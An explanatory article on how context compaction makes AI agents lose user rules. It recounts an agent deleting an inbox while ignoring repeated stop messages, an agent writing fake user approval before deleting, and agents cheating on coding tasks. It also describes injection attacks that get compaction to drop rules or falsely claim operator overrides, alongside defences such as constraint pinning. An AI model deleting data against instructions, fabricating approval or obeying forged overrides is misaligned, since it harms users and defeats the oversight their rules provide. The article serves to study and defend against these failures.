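On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". She said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. This apparently removed her main guardrail, although a small working memory can also protect an agent from old mistakes and planted text.

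### Three minutes in a real inbox

Willison reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. The agent was running on a Mac mini while she followed it from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. Meanwhile, the agent ran a command labeled "nuclear option", meant to trash all mail older than February 15 except what was on a list to keep. Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes.

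Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the number in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but she wrote afterward that she might have missed something. Li and colleagues cite the case as an example of an agent resisting shutdown, but the screenshot shows only that the agent kept running commands after she objected, not whether the model had read her messages.

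Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the instruction was vulnerable because it existed only in the chat, whereas OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. The agent added the rule to that file after the damage was done. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", but her messages all contained other words.

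Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", because the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so those weeks didn't test it. The same problem could arise with the email assistant, which first compacts after 300 emails. A developer who tested it on 250 would never see how a summary affects the user's rule.

### A reconstruction with 100 sessions

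Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with their test mailbox and an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. They used OpenClaw's summary prompt, which has a section for the user's constraints. The user asked for deletion suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. The deletion tool had no approval step, so only that instruction protected the mail. After compaction, a scripted user wrote "Keep going" or something similar, without authorizing any deletion.

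The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted email in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the rule was missing from the summary.

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The 100 sessions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wang and colleagues made only 20 summaries and continued each with five different messages. An agent may also be more likely to delete mail late in the job, when it has a list of suggestions ready, and the study had no equally long sessions without compaction for comparison.

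Wang and colleagues partly addressed this objection in a second experiment, where they restarted the agent from the same summaries but repeated the rule in the user's first message. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing rule probably accounts for more than half of the original 30. In one of the remaining 13, the agent wrote text resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails.

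### How often a rule survives

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints of different kinds, such as showing the user an email before sending it, never opening a confidential folder, and using metric units. They put one constraint near the start of a long history, compacted the history, and had a language model check whether the summary still contained it. On average, compaction preserved 17% of the constraints.

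That average combines very different results, including those of two simple methods that produce no written summary and preserved almost nothing. The table shows four of the combinations that use a language model, along with a separate extractor.

| Method | Tool-use histories | Research histories | Chat histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
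| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Separate extractor | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini did much better even though its histories were more than twice as long. The low scores for chat may be partly an artifact of the test setup, because Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate conversations into each chat history, and a summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date.

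*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that 81% of 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions survived compaction, but the losses were uneven. Compaction dropped only 6% of the constraints that described what to build, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A coding agent can often recover a lost requirement from the half-finished program, but nothing in the program shows that the user wanted to approve each change.

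Users can make a constraint a little more likely to survive. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, calling a constraint important raised its survival rate in tool-use histories from 24% to 38%. Repeating a constraint also helped, but the benefit leveled off after about 30 repetitions. Position mattered more. In a 100,000-token history, 36% of constraints survived when placed at the start, where users usually state them, compared with 80% when placed in the user's last message.

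The extractor uses a small model to read each user message as it arrives and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list. The scaffold adds this list after every summary, so keeping the instructions doesn't depend on the summary. This took at most 13 seconds of computing per 100,000-token history.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether losing a constraint changed an agent's behavior. For six constraints, they measured how often gpt-oss-120b complied when it could reply freely or call a tool.

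| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the constraint added after it | 99.7% |

Compaction removed nearly all of the constraint's effect. But the model complied most often when it had a short history with the constraint at the end. This supports limiting working memory, as long as the rules stay outside the summary. Wang and colleagues did not test repeating the constraint at the end of the full history, so some of the advantage may come from the constraint's position.

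### Many small summaries or one large one

A smaller window also means more frequent compaction. If each compaction preserves a rule with probability *s*, independently of the others, the rule survives *k* compactions with probability

*P* = *s*<sup>*k*</sup>.

With its limit of 100,000 tokens, the email assistant compacts once while working through 460 emails. With a limit of 20,000, it would compact about nine times, but each summary would cover less text and so be more likely to keep the rule. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use tests, rules survived about 90% of single compactions of 10,000-token histories. If each of nine compactions had a 90% chance of keeping the rule, the chance of it surviving all nine would be 0.9<sup>9</sup> ≈ 39%, hardly better than the 36% for a single compaction at 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their tests don't show which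 schedule is safer over a whole session.

### Separating deletion from length

An agent might break a rule after compaction because the rule is gone, or because long tasks make models less reliable in general. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tried to separate these explanations. Each test gave an agent a rule, a series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that the rule prohibited. A program checked the agent's tool call, for instance to see whether an email was going outside the company. If *v*(*H*, *r*) is the probability that the agent breaks the rule when it receives request *r* after history *H*, and *C*(*H*) is the compacted history, the effect of compaction is

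Δ = *v*(*C*(*H*), *r*) − *v*(*H*, *r*).

Chen ran seven models on nine tasks under seven conditions, three times each, for 1,323 runs. No model broke a rule while the full history was in its window. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 did so in 59%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, and GLM-5.1 never. When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the otherwise prohibited action in 47% of runs.

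For five of the models, Chen also used a language model to judge whether each summary still contained the rule. There were no violations in the 90 runs where the summary kept the rule, and violations in 38% of the 315 runs where it did not. In some of these runs an attacker was trying to get the rule removed, so the 38% does not describe ordinary compaction alone. Three other judges rechecked a smaller sample, and their majority verdicts gave similar rates of 0% and 40%.

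The clearest evidence about the cause comes from GLM-5.1, which never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. When Chen replaced the history with a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary returned the rate to zero, so deleting the rule was enough to cause the failure. Length could still matter, because 5,900 tokens is short for an agent. In the 100,000-token histories that Wang and colleagues used, models often ignored constraints that were still there.

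Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule across 15 runs per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record depended on writing its own summaries. When another model wrote them, GLM broke the rule in about half of the runs. Chen concludes that the summarizer, rather than the agent, causes the failure. That is a little too strong, because violation rates after DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. A developer who uses a cheaper model for summaries therefore needs to test it with the agent it will serve.

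### Local rules and trained norms

Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model could not have learned in training. The table shows the increase for each rule, averaged over the seven models.

| Rule | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Do not email anyone outside the company | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | 43 |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 |
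| Deploy software only in the approved region | 33 |
| Do not delete data from a live database | 14 |
| Do not read secret login keys | 10 |
| Do not reveal a customer's Social Security number | 0 |
| Do not switch off security logging | 0 |

The average increase was 50 points for the five local rules and 6 for the four general norms. Models often refuse to reveal Social Security numbers whether or not anyone reminds them, but emailing an outside lawyer is normally fine. The email assistant's rule is also local, since many users want old newsletters deleted. A safety test that covers only widely shared norms could therefore miss most of the damage from compaction.

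The violation rate also depends on how the scaffold shortens the history. When Chen cut the length allowed for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Over four compactions, violations rose from zero to 78%. Keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of runs, while a method that also kept the oldest message led to none. Rules in the system prompt were safe because the scaffold did not compact it. But users normally state their rules in the conversation, where compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points.

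The problem also appeared in widely used software. With DeepSeek as the agent, the violation rate was 65% with a summarizing memory built in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summarizer, and 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

### Pinning a rule, and where it fails

Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, resembles the extractor. The scaffold keeps rules in a protected list, excludes it from compaction, and inserts it word for word after every summary. This brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

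An outsider who can get text into an agent's history may also be able to deliberately make compaction drop a rule. All seven models broke rules under at least one version of this attack. Pinning protected the rules from the standard versions because the pinned list never passes through the summarizer.

Pinning is weaker when an attacker leaves the rule in place and disputes its authority. In a test with three models, recent text falsely presented as an operator update replacing the pinned rules raised violations from 0% to 17%. A label saying that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this only to 10%. The model receives both the real rule and the false update simply as text. Chen proposes letting operators change rules only through a separate channel, such as a settings page that the agent cannot write to.

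Pinning also depends on finding the rule. Chen excludes rules that nobody stated in a quotable form, and Wang and colleagues' extractor missed 5% to 10% of explicit ones. The model may not follow even a correctly pinned rule, so a limit on deletion is more secure if code outside the context window also enforces it.

### Does a smaller window make agents less capable?

Developers will be more willing to use small windows if agents can still do their work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested whether they can on long tasks in which agents reproduced machine-learning research, rebuilt existing programs without their source code, or trained small language models. The scaffold compacted the history by summarizing it at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 had about 5 compactions per run and GPT-5.4 had about 15. At the highest,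 they averaged one or two.

Scores barely changed for these two models, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 out of 1 on the research task at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its score on the programming task stayed roughly the same.

This is probably because the agents' progress was saved on disk. An agent that has forgotten what it did can reopen its program, run the tests and see what still fails. The task descriptions also stayed the same, and no user added instructions along the way.

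However, the thresholds covered only 16% to 38% of a million-token window, and even the lowest was larger than the email assistant's entire limit, so the results provide no evidence about a window of 10,000 tokens. The study used a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per task and setting, and excluded runs that produced no valid result. Scores on the model-training task varied too much to support any conclusion.

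The quality of the summaries also affected performance. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote them, GPT-5.4's research score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6 did about as well as before.

Even when the agents continued to perform well, their summaries left out rules. The programming task had three rules against cheating. The agent was not allowed to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything but its own work. About one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list lasting constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Opus 4.6.

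The losses grew more slowly than the formula for independent compactions predicts. If 69% of the rules survived each summary, almost none would remain after ten, but about a third did. This is probably partly because some models preserve rules much more reliably than others, which makes a single average survival rate misleading. The average for later summaries also includes only the agents that compacted that often, and Opus usually did not.

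The agents started to cheat before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain why they started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to repeat that rule in its summary. The study therefore shows that a good score can hide the loss of safety rules. The evidence that such losses change behavior comes from Chen and from Wang and colleagues.

### A small window with a large archive

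Summaries lose information permanently unless the scaffold keeps the original. *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Memex, a system developed at Accenture that keeps both the summary and the original. When the window fills, the agent writes a short summary with an index and stores the full records in a database. Each index entry has a label and a brief description. The agent can later request a record by its label, and the scaffold returns the exact text to the window. Memex never compresses the system prompt or the user's original task.

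If the summary has at most τ tokens, and the agent opens at most *B* records of at most *L* tokens each, its working memory needs no more than

τ + *BL*

tokens, besides the fixed instructions. With a 300-token summary and three records of 1,000 tokens, that is 3,300 tokens, whether the archive holds ten pages or ten million.

The developers trained a Qwen model to use this system through reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward for completing simulated household tasks and lost some of it for letting the window grow too large, repeating tool calls unnecessarily, or writing badly formed requests. Its success rate rose from 24.2% to 85.6%, while the peak size of its working memory fell from 16,934 to 9,634 tokens. It also learned to compress about three times per task instead of six or seven, and to open stored records six or seven times instead of once.

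These results show that a model can learn to work around a small window. Training may be essential, since saving the full history to a file did not improve scores in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The results don't establish whether a small window still hurts performance, because both figures are for agents using Memex, before and after training, with no comparison to an agent that had the full history. The developers also made the tasks depend on memory, for example by letting the agent look around a room only once.

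An archive can both help and harm safety. It preserves the user's exact words, and people can inspect it after an accident. But it also preserves harmful text, so if the email assistant archived page three and reopened it an hour later, the planted request for invoices would return word for word. An agent that has forgotten a rule may have no reason to search the archive for it, so important rules still need to be in the window at every step.

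### What to shorten and what to pin

Tool results are the best text to shorten first. The user's request takes up so little of the email assistant's window that summarizing it saves almost nothing and could lose the rule. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of programming tasks in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarizing them and cost less. The agents in that study also kept their original instructions, so shortening the history could not remove their rules. In a long chat, the user's messages may fill the window, and the scaffold then has to summarize them too.

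A scaffold that follows this approach could look like this:

```
on each user message m:
    pinned = pinned + find_rules(m)             # reads only the user's words
    history = history + [m]

before each model call:
    if too_long(fixed_text + history + pinned):
        history = clear_old_tool_results(history)
    if still too long:
        history = [summarize(history)]
    context = fixed_text + history + pinned     # rules last, word for word
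```

Shah and Kathrotia recommend pinning the user's constraints before any untrusted text enters the context window, so that a stranger's email cannot change them. After each compaction, a model would check whether the summary still reflects every pinned constraint, and ordinary code would block or repair the summary if one was missing. They also suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately, because otherwise a single untrusted email would make the whole summary untrusted.

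Pinned permissions need more care than pinned prohibitions. One of the 15 constraints in Wang and colleagues' test was an instruction never to ask for confirmation before making changes. This instruction could do the same harm as the notes in *The Memory Trap* if it were pinned without its context. A pinned permission should therefore expire when its task ends, while a prohibition can safely remain until the user withdraws it.

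Developers also need to test agents after compaction. They can set the context limit low enough that even a small test inbox triggers several summaries, then check what the summaries contain and what the agent does next.

### What a real limit would have to cover

An agent with a limited context window can still retain information elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia list four places where an agent's state can persist: the working context, the session history, the environment it acts in, and long-term memory. The table lists the model server's cache separately because the cache can remain after the text is gone from the prompt.

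| Where information can remain | Example in the email assistant | What a strict limit would require |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The current page of emails | Clearing it between tasks |
| Session history | A transcript saved on disk | Preventing the agent from reloading it |
| Long-term memory | Notes about the user's preferences | Restricting what the agent writes and loads |
| Environment | Drafts, folder names and saved files | Resetting or isolating whatever the agent can change |
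| Server cache | Stored calculations from earlier text | Rebuilding it when the scaffold removes the text |

Sub-agents can also return information that the main agent no longer holds. The environment is the hardest place to control. A developer can delete the email assistant's notes, but resetting its drafts and folders would undo the work the user asked for.

What to restrict depends on the purpose of the limit. To stop a planted instruction from persisting, the scaffold has to block every route by which that text could return, but it can keep the user's rules and a log that only people can read. A limit meant to cap the agent's ability would also have to cover the useful files and archives that probably kept the coding agents' scores steady and let Memex work with a small window. Neither study removed them, so how much a limit on every store would reduce performance is still unknown.
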